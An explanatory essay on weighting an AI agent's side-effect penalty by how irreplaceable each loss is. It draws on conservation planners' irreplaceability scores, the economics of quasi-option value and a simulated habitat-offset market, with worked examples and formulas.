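# Weighting an AI agent's impact penalty by how irreplaceable each loss is

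## Irreversible and irreplaceable losses, and what an impact penalty is

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward when the agent changes its environment. Researchers proposed such penalties because nobody can list everything an agent should leave alone while doing a task. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent asked to remove a computer virus. The agent should not delete files unnecessarily, but its instructions may well not mention those files. A penalty on change in general applies to them even if nobody lists them.

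The penalties that Krakovna and colleagues tested give equal weight to every possible state of the environment, or to every goal on a list. People who manage real losses rarely weight them equally. Since the 1990s, conservation planners, who choose which land to set aside for nature, have scored sites by irreplaceability, which is how close a site is to being essential for meeting the planners' targets. The last home of a species scores higher than a marsh whose species also live in ten other marshes. If designers did the same for AI agents, the penalty for destroying something would depend on what is left that could replace it.

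### Two properties that come apart

A loss is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state. It is irreplaceable if nothing that remains can serve the same purpose. Many of the worst losses are both, but each can occur without the other.

Suppose an agent tidying a computer deletes a cache file, a temporary copy of data that a program keeps to save time. Once new data has overwritten the disk space, the file can't be recovered. This loss is irreversible but replaceable, and hardly anyone minds it, because the program builds another cache file the next time it runs. If the agent deletes the only copy of a manuscript, the loss is both irreversible and irreplaceable, because the author can't replace that book by writing another. A warehouse robot that pushes a box a metre to the left causes neither kind of loss, since it can push the box back and another box would have done as well.

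The remaining combination is a loss that is reversible but irreplaceable, such as when someone switches off a one-of-a-kind machine that will start again without trouble. No other machine can do its work, so the loss is irreplaceable until the machine restarts. How much harm this does depends on who needs the machine in the meantime and for how long.

The difference between losing a cache file and losing a manuscript also exists in ecology. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, compare the death of one animal with the loss of the last pair able to breed. Both are irreversible, but few people beyond those directly involved worry about a single death while the population can still reproduce, whereas losing the last pair destroys genetic information that exists nowhere else. They draw a parallel with an investor who builds too large a factory and cannot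 get the money back, a loss that is usually negligible for the economy as a whole. The industrial counterpart of extinction would be the loss of all the information needed to build such equipment again.

Both properties depend on how one describes the loss. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that because time runs one way, every loss is irreversible if described narrowly enough. A person who plays tennis instead of working, for example, never gets that afternoon back. The philosopher Neil Manson gives a harder case, in which a dam will kill all the native trout in a river, but people can later remove the dam and restock the river with trout from elsewhere. Persson (2016), in *What are the core ideas behind the Precautionary Principle?*, answers that whether this effect is irreversible depends on the value at stake, which the people affected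 have to settle. The effect is irreversible if they care about the native trout, but it may not be if they care about having fish to eat.

That answer is reasonable, but it treats finding a substitute as a kind of reversal. By the same reasoning, the deleted cache is a reversible loss, because the program will soon have a cache again. For a penalty, it is clearer to ask separately whether this particular thing can come back and whether anything else would do. Persson also uses both ideas, calling for extra precaution where the effects may be irreversible and severe and the values at stake are irreplaceable.

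*The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) found 91 articles that made substantive use of these terms, 74.7% of which did not explicitly define them. The review distinguishes a categorical sense, in which no reversal is possible, as with extinction, from a relative sense, in which reversal takes longer than people can wait. Data losses need the same distinction, because a file that a technician can recover in six weeks is effectively lost to someone who needs it tomorrow.

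Whether a substitute will do also depends on what the original is for, so calling a thing replaceable assumes a view about its purpose. Fisher and Krutilla observe that most museum visitors could not tell a master's painting from a pupil's copy, yet suspicion of forgery alone drastically lowers the price a connoisseur will pay. A restored forest may satisfy campers and still be useless to a biologist who wants to study an undisturbed one.

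### Why it can pay to wait

Irreversible choices deserve extra weight when the person choosing will know more later. Arrow and Fisher (1974) gave the classic argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. In their example, as Sunstein retells it, the authorities can keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cutting. If they do not yet know what the forest is worth, cutting it now destroys the trees and also removes the chance to decide with better information. Economists call the value of that chance quasi-option value.

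A small example shows the size of the effect. Developing a piece of land pays 10 in each of two periods. Preserving it pays nothing in the first period and either 34 or 0 in the second, with equal odds. The planner learns which before the second period begins. Development is irreversible, but a planner who preserved the land can still develop it in the second period and collect 10.

| Plan | First period | Second period, if preservation pays 34 | Second period, if preservation pays 0 | Expected total |
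|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Preserve for good | 0 | 34 | 0 | 17 |
| Wait, learn, then choose | 0 | 34 | 10 | 22 |

A planner who ignores learning compares 20 from developing with 17 from preserving, and develops. A planner who can wait, learn and then choose expects 22 from waiting (half of 34 plus half of 10), and so preserves the land for now. The land is the same in both cases, and the decisions differ only because the second planner counts the option to choose after learning.

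*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) defines quasi-option value exactly, as the value of preserving now for a planner who expects to learn, minus the value of preserving now for one who does not. Here that is 22 − 17 = 5, which is more than development's lead of 3, so waiting is better. (Traeger's full rule adds the value of being able to develop later without having learned anything. That is zero in this example, because preserving yields 17 and developing late yields only 10.) Investment theorists use a different quantity, the best result with waiting allowed minus the best result without it, which is 22 − 20 = 2. The two are easy to confuse because the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, ends up giving that name to the second quantity. Both quantities favor waiting here.

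The argument holds only with uncertainty, irreversibility and the prospect of learning together. Without learning, waiting is worth 17 again and the planner should develop. The planner should also develop at once if the land could be restored for free, taking 10 immediately and expecting the same 22 from an unrestricted choice in the second period, for a total of 32.

If restoration has a cost, the planner would pay it only if preservation turned out to be worth 34, which happens half the time. Each unit of cost therefore lowers the expected value of developing at once, which was 32, by half a unit. At a cost of 20, developing at once and waiting are both worth 22. Above that, waiting is better, even though restoration remains possible. This fits Sunstein's suggestion that reversibility may be a continuum, where the useful question is what reversal would cost. A yes-or-no label on each action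 would leave out that cost.

Learning changes the decision only if the chance of the 34 is between about 42% and 59%. Below that range, even a planner who expects to learn should develop now, and above it, a planner who ignores learning would preserve the land anyway.

Fisher and Krutilla's example of Yellowstone National Park illustrates the asymmetry. A legislature that protects the geysers can later change its mind and let power plants use the underground steam. If it allows the power plants first, the falling pressure will eventually stop the geysers, and no technology can restart them.

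The case for waiting has limits. Hanemann (1985) stresses in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. If people can learn what lies in the ground only by digging, waiting gives them no new information about it. Acting and waiting can also both cause irreversible losses. Sunstein notes that cutting greenhouse gas emissions takes investment that no one can recover, and that it may push countries towards nuclear power, which has lasting risks. Similarly, an agent with a failing disk may risk permanent data loss whether it repairs the disk or holds off.

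There is little evidence on how large quasi-option value is in practice, and it is mixed. The OECD describes research on Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as what the forest is worth to people elsewhere in the world. In a survey about water quality at an Iowa lake, the cost of committing before learning came to more than 75% of what people would pay on average, though the sample was only 158.

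The OECD warns that quasi-option value is the gain from a better way of deciding, not a part of a forest's worth to be added to the value of its timber and birds. A designer therefore cannot build it into a penalty as a fixed value for each object, because it shrinks as people learn and disappears when there is nothing left to find out.

### Losses that money does not make good

Some losses would trouble people even if there were nothing left to learn. Sunstein separates two ideas behind the word "irreversible". One is option value, as in the redwood argument. The other comes from environmental ethics and concerns the loss of things that are unique because they are qualitatively distinct. People do not value a species, a beach or a friendship the way they value a sum of money, and a payment does not replace what is lost. Sunstein thinks option value best suits climate change and uniqueness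 best suits extinction.

Either of the two can occur without the other. If the planner in the example knew for certain that preservation would yield 34, quasi-option value would be zero. But if the land also held the last population of some plant, destroying that population would still be a loss of the kind Sunstein means. Conversely, a company that invests in specialised equipment before it knows the demand gives up a valuable option, even if nothing unique is at stake.

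People trade unique things against ordinary ones, so uniqueness does not make something infinitely valuable. They will pay only a limited amount, for example, to protect an endangered species. The loss of something unique can also be small. Sunstein gives the example of a wisdom tooth, whose loss is irreversible but calls for no special precautions. The weakness of the uniqueness idea is that it is hard to put into operation, as Sunstein concedes, and he recommends no particular rule.

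Conservation planners use a narrower sense of irreplaceability, which is easier to check. In this sense, a thing is irreplaceable if nothing that remains can serve in its place, whether or not money could compensate for its loss. A one-of-a-kind machine is irreplaceable if nothing else could do its work, even if its owner would gladly sell it. For many things, a person with a good inventory can find out whether a substitute exists.

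### Agents, rewards and penalties

Impact penalties come from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a program, called the agent, learns from numerical feedback. A state is a full description of the agent's surroundings at one moment, such as the positions of a robot, a box and a vase in a room. An action is something the agent can do next, such as taking one step left. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and it learns to maximize its total reward over time.

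An agent gives no weight to anything its reward leaves out. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the problem with two tasks. In one, an agent has to get from one point to another quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, it has to make an omelette, which means breaking eggs. Both kinds of breakage are irreversible, but the designers want the agent to go round the vase and break the eggs. A flat ban on irreversible changes would protect the vase, but it would also stop the agent from making the omelette, however much the designers wanted it.

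A penalty is more flexible than a ban. At each step, the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

where *r* is the ordinary reward for taking action *a* in state *s* at time *t*. The term *d* measures how far the resulting state lies from a baseline, written *s′*, which is the state used for comparison: for example, what would have happened had the agent done nothing. The number β sets how heavily the penalty counts.

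As an invented example, let *d* be 1 each for a broken vase and for the eggs broken to make an omelette, and let β be 10. If walking round the vase reduces the agent's reward by 2, the agent walks round it, because breaking it would bring a penalty of 10. If the omelette earns a reward of 50, the agent breaks the eggs. It would also break the vase if β were 1, and it would not make the omelette if β were 60.

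But the agent avoided the vase only because the detour lost it little reward. If the detour reduced its reward by 15, the agent would break the vase, whether it came from a supermarket or was the last of its kind. Increasing β does not help, because it also raises the penalty for breaking supermarket vases and eggs by the same factor.

A more general version of *d*, also from Krakovna and colleagues, has room for the difference:

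$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_x w_x \, f\big(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\big)$$

Here *x* ranges over sources of value, which the designer chooses. *V* is how much of each source a given state offers, so the difference inside the brackets is how much of that source the agent's behaviour has lost compared with the baseline. The function *f* determines how that difference is counted, and one common choice counts losses and ignores gains. Each source has its own weight *w*. In relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues favour, the sources are all the states the agent could reach and every weight is the same.

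One of their suggestions for further work is to replace equal weights with a separate weight for each state, learned from human feedback, because people care about some states far more than others. That could work for a modest number of things, but it is harder when a thing's importance depends on what else has survived. Someone asked about a file while five copies exist will rightly say that it hardly matters, but that answer will be out of date once only one copy is left.

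Conservation planners routinely deal with this problem. They calculate a site's irreplaceability from their targets and from what remains elsewhere, and they can recalculate it after each loss. Could irreplaceability supply the weights *w*?

Whether the weight should account for substitutes depends on what the designer chooses as the sources of value. If a source is a particular file, the unweighted penalty for deleting it is the same whether or not a copy exists, so only the weight can account for the copy. If the source is people's ability to read the text, deleting one of two copies doesn't change *V*, so the penalty is already zero. Lowering the weight because of the spare copy would then count the same substitute twice.

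## Measuring which sites are irreplaceable: reserve planning since 1994

In the early 1990s, Robert Pressey and colleagues were planning nature reserves in New South Wales, Australia. They wanted the reserves to represent every natural feature of a region. A feature is anything planners want to keep, such as a species or a vegetation type, and its target is the amount they must keep. Computer programs could already find a set of sites that met all the targets, but in most regions many other sets would have met them too. A planner looking at one set could not tell which of its sites had substitutes.

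In 1994, Pressey's group therefore defined a site's irreplaceability as the percentage of all successful sets that include it. Kukkala and Moilanen (2012), in *Core concepts of spatial prioritisation in systematic conservation planning*, quote the group's two descriptions of irreplaceability, as what a site could contribute to the goal and as how much the options for reaching the goal shrink if the site is lost.

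### Counting combinations

Suppose a region has four sites and three features, and planners need at least one example of each feature. Site A holds features 1 and 2, site B holds feature 1, site C holds feature 2 and site D holds feature 3. The four sites form 16 possible combinations, counting the empty one. Five of them contain all three features: A+D, A+B+D, A+C+D, B+C+D and all four sites.

| Site | Features | Successful combinations that include the site | Successful combinations that include the site and fail without it |
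|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| B | 1 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| C | 2 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| D | 3 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |

The third column follows the 1994 definition. D scores 100% because no other site has feature 3. A holds more features than D but scores less, because B and C together can replace it.

This way of counting gives a score of 50% even to a site that contributes nothing. If we add a fifth site, E, a car park with none of the features, each of the five successful combinations comes in two versions, one with E and one without. E therefore occurs in half of them and scores 50%. B's score of 60% is only 10 points higher, so it means much less than it seems to.

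Ferrier, Pressey and Barrett (2000), in *A new predictor of the irreplaceability of areas*, count only the combinations of sites for which a given site is critical. *From Continental Priorities to Local Conservation*, a study of where to protect African tortoises, gives the ratio as the number of combinations that meet the targets but would miss them without the site, divided by the number of all combinations that meet the targets.

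The last column of the table shows this ratio for each site. A is critical in three combinations, since only the set of all four sites still meets the target without it. B is critical only in B+C+D. The car park is never critical, so it scores zero.

If combinations of every size count, the newer percentage is always 100 less than twice the older one. This is because adding a site to a successful combination that lacks it always produces another successful combination, and these are exactly the combinations in which the site is present but not critical. The two measures therefore rank the sites in the same order, but only the newer one gives zero to a site that contributes nothing.

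Both scores change when someone reserves or destroys a site. If planners reserve A, B and C drop to zero on the newer measure, because A already covers features 1 and 2. If loggers clear A instead, B+C+D is the only successful combination left, and B and C rise to 100%.

### Estimating a count that nobody can finish

Each extra site doubles the number of combinations. Thirty sites give more than a billion combinations, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Real plans often involve thousands of sites. Ferrier and colleagues therefore estimated the count with the central limit theorem, the result that a sum of many independent quantities tends to follow a bell curve.

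In a simplified version, a coin toss decides whether each site is included in a combination. The total area of a given habitat in the combination is then a sum of many independent amounts, so it roughly follows a bell curve. The curve's average and spread follow from the areas at the individual sites, so nobody has to list the combinations. The part of the curve above the target estimates the share of combinations that succeed. A site is critical when the other sites fall short of the target by no more than the area it would add, and the curve also estimates how often this happens.

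Suppose there are 100 sites with 10 hectares of a habitat each, and the target is 600 hectares. A random combination of sites contains 500 hectares on average, with a standard deviation of 50. Based on the curve, about 2.9% of combinations meet the target, and any given site is critical in about 23% of those. Because the sites are identical, the combinations can also be counted exactly, which gives 23% as well.

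The estimate covers one feature at a time, and Ferrier and colleagues offer two techniques for handling several. A site's summed irreplaceability is the total of its scores for all its features. *Plant and animal endemism in the eastern Andean slope*, a study of species found nowhere else, calculated this total for map squares. Its target was 25 squares for each species, or every occupied square if the species lived in fewer than 25. Squares with several species with small ranges received the highest totals.

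Planners used these estimates in negotiations over forests. Work on the C-Plan software began in 1995, according to Pressey, Watts and colleagues (2009) in *The C-Plan Conservation Planning System*. In an interview, Current Conservation's *Systematic Conservation Planning*, Pressey recalled that a new state government wanted to expand the forest reserves and paid for the program. People could add areas to the reserve system or remove them and see how the options changed. In the 1998 talks over the northeastern forests, the map covered 198 types of forest ecosystem, and the program recalculated the scores whenever the negotiators provisionally reserved a block of forest.

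A different program, Marxan, gives a rougher substitute for the count. It searches for low-cost sets of sites that meet the targets. Because the search is random, the sets differ somewhat between runs, so planners run it many times and record how often each site appears. Kukkala and Moilanen caution that this selection frequency depends on how well the search converges as well as on a site's importance.

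Searching for the cheapest set also affects the result. If all four sites in the table cost the same, the cheapest successful set is A+D, so a perfect search would select A every time, even though B and C together can replace it.

How much this matters depends on the site. *Conservation planning with irreplaceability* (Carwardine et al., 2007) compared the two programs on ecosystems in the Brigalow Belt region of Queensland. Sites with rare ecosystems were almost always irreplaceable under either program.

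### Alpha: how much of the surplus is at stake

Baisero, Schuster and Plumptre (2022), in *Redefining and mapping global irreplaceability*, argue that the definition itself is part of the problem. They call a score based on combinations "extrinsic" because it depends on sets of other sites, and the computing it requires grows exponentially.

The first complaint applies, for example, to a region with 1,000 hectares of a habitat, a target of 600 hectares, and one site that holds 100. If the other 900 hectares are divided into nine sites of 100 hectares each, the first site is critical in 33% of the successful combinations. If they form a single site, that site meets the target by itself and the first site scores zero. The score changes even though the two cases differ only in the boundaries drawn around the rest of the land.

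Baisero and colleagues set out five axioms that a measure should satisfy if it is to be stable and useful for conservation, and they designed a score to satisfy them. For a single feature, the score is called alpha:

$$\alpha = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{amount at the site}}{\text{total amount} - \text{target}}\right)$$

The total includes the site itself. The denominator is the surplus, the amount of the feature that could be lost before the target became unreachable. Alpha is the share of that surplus that would be lost if the site were lost.

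In the example, the surplus is 400 hectares, so the 100-hectare site scores 100/400 = 0.25, no matter how the other land is divided. If the target is 900 hectares, the surplus is 100 and the site scores 1. Losing it would leave exactly 900 hectares. If the target is 950, the surplus is 50 and the fraction is 2, which is capped at 1.

Calculating alpha takes only three numbers, so a computer can score a million sites without considering combinations of them. Planners have to update the numbers as land disappears. If developers clear four 100-hectare sites one after another, the first scores 0.25, the second 0.33, the third 0.5 and the fourth 1. Someone who calculated all four scores at the start would record 0.25 for each and miss the growing danger. The same arithmetic could apply to copies of a file.

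Alpha and the combination count can differ widely. In the earlier example with 100 sites of 10 hectares, alpha is 10/400, or 0.025, while the count gives 23%. The count is high because many of the random combinations that reach 600 hectares only just reach it, so removing one small site would often leave them short. That is relevant to a planner who is assembling reserves, but alpha more directly measures the harm from losing one site while all the others still stand.

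The formula does not settle how to score sites when a species' target can no longer be met, for example when it needs 110 square kilometres and only 100 remain. Baisero (2025), in *Alpha, Beta and Gamma Proximity to Irreplaceability*, the manual for a software package, leaves this choice to the user. By default, every site where the species occurs scores 1, which treats all its remaining habitat as essential. With the "triage" setting, these sites all score 0, which gives up on the species, at least for the purpose of scoring.

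Most sites hold several features. A second score, beta, combines their alphas by multiplying together the amounts by which each falls short of 1:

$$\beta = 1 - (1-\alpha_1)(1-\alpha_2)\cdots(1-\alpha_n)$$

A site with alphas of 0.25 and 0.5 has a beta of 1 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. If any alpha is 1, beta is also 1, so a site that is useful but replaceable for many species cannot score higher than one that is irreplaceable for a single species.

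Beta has two drawbacks. It cannot separate a site that is irreplaceable for one species from a site that is irreplaceable for ten, since both score 1. Baisero has added a third score, gamma, for ranking such sites. Its whole-number part counts the features with an alpha of 1, and its decimal part is the beta of the rest. Alphas of 0.1, 0.32, 1 and 1 thus give a gamma of about 2.39. (Simply adding the alphas also keeps such sites apart, and the sum can serve as a price for damage.)

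The other drawback is that many small alphas produce a high beta. A site with 50 features, each with an alpha of only 0.05, has a beta of 0.92, even though none of the 50 is close to irreplaceable there. A site with a single feature whose alpha is 0.9 has a slightly lower beta. Determining whether a particular loss has a substitute therefore requires looking at the separate alphas too.

### Richness, rarity and complementarity

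Planners used other measures of a site's worth before 1994, and people still confuse them with irreplaceability. The simplest is richness, the number of features at a site. In the four-site example, A is the richest, but D is the only one planners cannot do without.

Data on birds show a similar gap. Di Marco, Brooks and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the relative irreplaceability of important bird and biodiversity areas*, studied sites in Australia, southern Africa and Europe that conservationists had already identified as important for birds. Each site qualifies because of particular species, such as threatened birds or birds with small ranges. The researchers ran Marxan 1,000 times for each analysis and used selection frequency to measure irreplaceability. A site's selection frequency was only weakly related to its number of qualifying species. In Australia and southern Africa, the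 relationship was stronger when they counted only threatened species or species with small ranges. In Europe, it was positive only for species with small ranges.

Rarity, unlike irreplaceability, doesn't depend on the target. If an orchid grows in two meadows of equal size and the target is one meadow, the orchid is rare but either meadow can replace the other. A common grassland can also contain irreplaceable sites if planners need nearly all of it to meet their target. In practice, rarity and irreplaceability often occur together, as with the rare ecosystems in Queensland, because planners tend to set high targets for rare features and have few places to meet them.

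Irreplaceability is not dependably linked to rarity, though. *Uniqueness of Protected Areas for Conservation Strategies in the European Union* reports only weak correlations between published irreplaceability scores and two measures of rarity, and very few protected areas account for them. But the scores hardly varied among these European areas, so any correlation would have been hard to detect.

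Complementarity is what a site would add to the existing reserves. With no reserves yet, A adds two features and each of the others adds one, so a planner using complementarity starts with A. Once A is reserved, B and C add nothing. Choosing sites this way is a good way to build a cheap reserve system, and Kukkala and Moilanen note that many authors treat complementarity as the defining concept of the field. But complementarity is a poor measure of irreplaceability, since the planner's first choice here, A, has substitutes. Baisero and colleagues make the same criticism of planners who use it as a stand-in for irreplaceability.

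The tortoise study first scored every map cell as though none were protected, to map the value of the land itself. It then separately scored how well each cell would complement the existing reserves. The first calculation shows what would be lost if a place disappeared, even if that place is already a reserve. The second is for deciding what to protect next.

None of these scores measures the cost of using a substitute. Cabeza and Moilanen proposed a measure that does, replacement cost, in 2006. It is the difference between the best possible reserve system and the best one that leaves out a given site. Suppose A costs 3, B and C cost 2 each, and D costs 1. The cheapest successful set is A+D, which costs 4. Without A, the planners need B+C+D, which costs 5, so A's replacement cost is 1. B's is zero because the cheapest set does not use it. Without D, no set succeeds, so the planners miss the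 target however much they spend.

### Adding vulnerability

An irreplaceable site may be in no danger, so planners pair irreplaceability with vulnerability, the risk that people will convert or degrade a site. Kukkala and Moilanen trace the pairing to the first papers by Pressey's group. In 2000 Chris Margules and Pressey set out a widely used version, which plots each site's irreplaceability against its vulnerability.

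Sites that are high on both axes come first for protection, because they are the most likely to disappear and have the fewest substitutes. A rocky range that no farmer wants may be just as irreplaceable, but its protection can wait. A site on good farmland with many substitutes needs at least temporary protection, because each loss makes the remaining substitutes more important. Margules and Pressey preferred the graph to a single combined score because the rocky range and the farmland could both get the same middling score, even though they need different action.

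For an impact penalty, irreplaceability matters more than vulnerability, because the penalty applies to damage the agent itself does. The vulnerability of the substitutes still matters, though. A marsh with ten equivalents has a low irreplaceability score today, but if developers are about to drain those ten, the score greatly understates the loss.

### Key Biodiversity Areas and other uses today

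Key Biodiversity Areas are sites that contribute significantly to the global persistence of biodiversity. Conservationists have traditionally identified such sites with thresholds, such as a minimum number of individuals of a threatened species. Unlike an irreplaceability score, a threshold lets people assess one site at a time without knowing what exists elsewhere.

The study of bird areas tested whether the two approaches pick out the same places. Selection frequency was significantly higher inside the bird areas than outside in all three regions, although the difference was much smaller in Europe. Di Marco and colleagues attribute the smaller difference to Europe having more bird areas and fewer species with small ranges. They also point out that a wetland where a widespread bird gathers in large numbers may pass a threshold and still have a low irreplaceability score. They add that a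 site just below every threshold may be important because it has an unusual mix of species.

Their results informed the proposal for criterion E of the global standard for Key Biodiversity Areas. This criterion lets a site qualify through a high irreplaceability score even if it meets none of the thresholds. Few sites have qualified this way. A researcher at Sapienza University of Rome attributes this to a lack of clear guidelines and set out to help write them by testing how the scores respond to geographical scale and data quality.

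The largest application so far is the global map by Baisero and colleagues, which covers 29,837 species of land vertebrates and more than a million map cells. They estimate that at least 3.5% of the world's land is highly irreplaceable, and 47.6% of the highly irreplaceable cells lie in 12 countries. They argue that the highly irreplaceable land should be part of the 30% of the planet that governments were considering protecting by 2030. The map does not cover plants, insects or freshwater life, so a cell with a low score may still be the only home of a species from one of those groups.

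Planners have also applied the idea to things other than species. *Identifying conservation priorities and management strategies based on ecosystem services* describes a study that scored land in the Chinese city of Harbin by the services nature provides. The study used the same ratio as Ferrier and colleagues and identified 12 priority areas. For migratory birds, *Identifying priority wetland sites in the East Asian-Australasian Flyway* lists irreplaceability among the principles for choosing wetlands in ten Asian countries.

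Alpha has not replaced the older score. Users of the planning software prioritizr can calculate the 2000 version with one command, *eval_ferrier_importance*, which returns a score for each feature and a total for each site.

### The dependence on targets and scale

All these scores depend on a target somebody chose. The 100-hectare site that scored 0.25 with a target of 600 hectares, and 1 with a target of 900, would score 0.11 with a target of 100. A developer and a conservationist who disagree about the target will disagree about whether the site is replaceable, even if they agree on every fact about the land. A prioritizr tutorial, *Chapter 6 Importance*, has students lower the targets from 30% to 10% to see how the scores change.

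Di Marco and colleagues tested this on the Australian birds. Their main analysis set a target of 100% of the range for species with very small ranges and 10% for widespread species, with a sliding scale in between. They repeated it twice, with a flat target of 5% and then 20% for every species. The bird areas scored higher than the surrounding land in all three analyses, but the size of the difference depended largely on the target they chose, and the difference was less evident with the low flat targets.

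Scale poses a similar problem. Suppose a county has one salt marsh, the country has 50 of the same size, and the target is half of the marshes at either scale. Within the county, the marsh has an alpha of 1. Within the country, the surplus is 25 marshes, so its alpha is 0.04. Both figures are correct, but the county figure matters to residents who want a marsh nearby, while the national one matters for keeping the habitat in existence.

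Irreplaceability also depends on the size of the units being scored. Di Marco and colleagues give the example of a bird area that covers two map cells, each with half of a species' global range. The area is totally irreplaceable, even if neither cell is. With a target of 40% of the range, each cell has an alpha of 50/60, or 0.83, and the two together score 1. An official who approved clearing each cell separately, using the original scores, would find a substitute both times and let the species die out.

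The paper cites a global analysis whose results held for map cells from under 2 to 20 kilometres across. This is only partly reassuring, because the paper's own cells were larger, at about 28 kilometres across in southern Africa and 50 kilometres in Australia and Europe.

Planners can reasonably reply that every method involves discretionary choices. Di Marco and colleagues note that thresholds are discretionary too. One common threshold counts a bird's range as restricted if it is below 50,000 square kilometres, a figure that matches no natural dividing line. A written target at least lets others see the choice, challenge it and recalculate. Targets also don't have to be arbitrary. Kukkala and Moilanen explain that planners often derive them from what a species needs to keep its extinction risk low. This is harder for a habitat type, where planners may have little more than a round percentage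 to go on.

The choice of target and region matters much less for the most irreplaceable sites. If a site is the only place on Earth where a species lives, its alpha is 1 for any target above zero and any region that contains the site. Targets and scale most affect the scores of sites that have a few substitutes.

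## Pricing damage by irreplaceability: a simulated land market

Planners designed irreplaceability scores for choosing reserves, but the scores can also be used to set prices. *Systematic nature positive markets* (Bush, Simpson and Hanley, 2024) simulates a market in which anyone who destroys habitat pays in proportion to how irreplaceable it is. The simulated landowners care only about money. This makes the market a useful test for an impact penalty, because an AI agent likewise gives no weight to a loss unless the loss lowers its reward.

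Landowners in the market trade biodiversity offsets, which are gains for nature in one place that compensate for damage in another. Each site has one owner, who can farm it, build houses on it or restore it as habitat. To build, a developer must buy credits from farmers who switch to conservation. Farmers sell only if the payment covers their lost income and any restoration costs, and developers buy only if they will still profit from the houses.

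### Adding up alpha

The number of credits a developer needs is the site's summed alpha, which adds up its share of the surplus for each species. A site with alphas of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.4 therefore requires 0.75 credits. The developer's profit is

$$V - p \sum_s \alpha_s$$

where *V* is the gain from building before paying for credits, *p* is the price of one credit and the sum covers every species at the site. This has the same form as an agent's reward minus an impact penalty, with *p* in the place of β.

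The charge affects where people build as well as whether they build. Suppose one field is worth 100 to a developer and has a summed alpha of 0.5, while another is worth 150 and has a summed alpha of 1.5. The first yields 200 per credit and the second only 100, so the simulation develops the first field before the second, even though the second is worth more. Similarly, it restores the sites that cost least per credit first.

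Beta would make a poor price. Bush and colleagues avoid it because beta is 1 whether a site is irreplaceable for one species or for many. It would also give developers a discount for harming several species at once. If a site's only species has an alpha of 0.9, beta is 0.9. Adding a second species with an alpha of 0.5 raises beta to 0.95. The developer would pay 0.05 for harming the second species on this site, but 0.5 on a site where it lived alone. If the price were the sum of the alphas, the developer would pay 0.5 for harming that species on either site.

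Summing also has a weakness, because many small losses can outweigh a total one. Building on a field with 30 species, each with an alpha of 0.1, requires 3 credits, while building on a field with only the last population of a newt species requires 1. If price were the only obstacle, a developer would prefer to build on the newt's field.

### A ban, and new scores after every trade

Bush and colleagues prevent this by banning development on any site that has an alpha of 1 for at least one species, whatever the developer offers to pay. The simulation also recalculates every score after every trade.

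A made-up example shows why the ban needs up-to-date scores. Suppose the newt has 100 hectares of habitat and farmers could restore another 50. The simulation sets each species' target at its existing habitat plus 20% of what farmers could restore, so the newt's target is 110 hectares. Because this is more than the habitat that exists today, the total has to include the restorable land. The total is then 150 hectares, which leaves a surplus of 40 over the target.

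One farm has 20 hectares of newt habitat and an alpha of 0.5, and another has 25 hectares and an alpha of 0.63. A developer may build on either. Once someone builds on the first, the surplus of habitat above the 110-hectare target shrinks to 20 hectares, so the second farm's alpha rises to 1 and the ban protects it. If the scores had not been updated, developers could have built on both farms, leaving at most 105 hectares.

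If the scores are correct at every trade, the ban and the recalculation together guarantee that no series of permitted trades can put a target out of reach. An alpha below 1 means the site holds less than the surplus, so building there leaves some surplus. This guarantee doesn't depend on the simulation, which is needed to find out whether farmers would restore enough land to meet the targets and how much that would cost.

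Scores can also fall. Once the protected sites hold enough of a species to meet its target, that species adds nothing to the price of any other site, so developers no longer pay for destroying its remaining habitat. Some species still ended up above their targets because they also lived on sites that farmers restored for other species.

### What the simulation found

The simulated landscape was a grid of 64 by 64 sites. At the start, 70% were farmland, 20% were conservation land and 10% were developed land. Bush and colleagues created three communities of 200 species each. In one, the species were spread evenly along an environmental gradient. In the other two, they were moderately or strongly crowded towards one end, so some areas had many more species than others. The researchers ran the market on subsets of 5 to 50 species, with ten repeats of each simulation.

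They compared the result with the cheapest set of sites that met every target, which they found with prioritizr. They also reran the market with three other ways of scoring a site.

| Score that set the price | Runs that met every target |
|---|---|
| Summed alpha, recalculated after each trade | All, provided developers could pay enough to keep trading |
| Rarity, recalculated after each trade | 2% |
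| Rarity, fixed at the start | 22% |
| Species richness | 1% |

The land protected by the irreplaceability market cost 2–11% more than the land protected under the optimal plan, a small difference for a market that settled one trade at a time with no overall plan. *Systematic Nature Positive Markets* (2023), the accepted manuscript of the same paper, notes that the optimal plan assumes a planner with full control over which sites to protect. In the market, developers could outbid conservation for some of those sites, so more expensive ones had to be protected instead. The gap narrowed as the number of species grew, because there were fewer ways to meet all the targets.

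In the few runs where the other markets met every target, they needed more sites and cost 115–130% as much as the irreplaceability market. Those runs involved species with narrow ranges, and none involved many species.

Fixed rarity weights did better than updated ones. Bush and colleagues explain the 22% by their choice of targets, which were proportional to how much of each species was available. Suppose a common bird has 1,000 hectares and a target of 400, while an orchid has 10 hectares and a target of 4. Rarity weights count a hectare of orchid habitat as much as 100 hectares of bird habitat, which is right in this case because each is a quarter of the species' target. If the orchid's target were 9 hectares, its surplus would shrink from 6 hectares to 1 and its alphas would rise sharply, but its rarity weight would stay the same.

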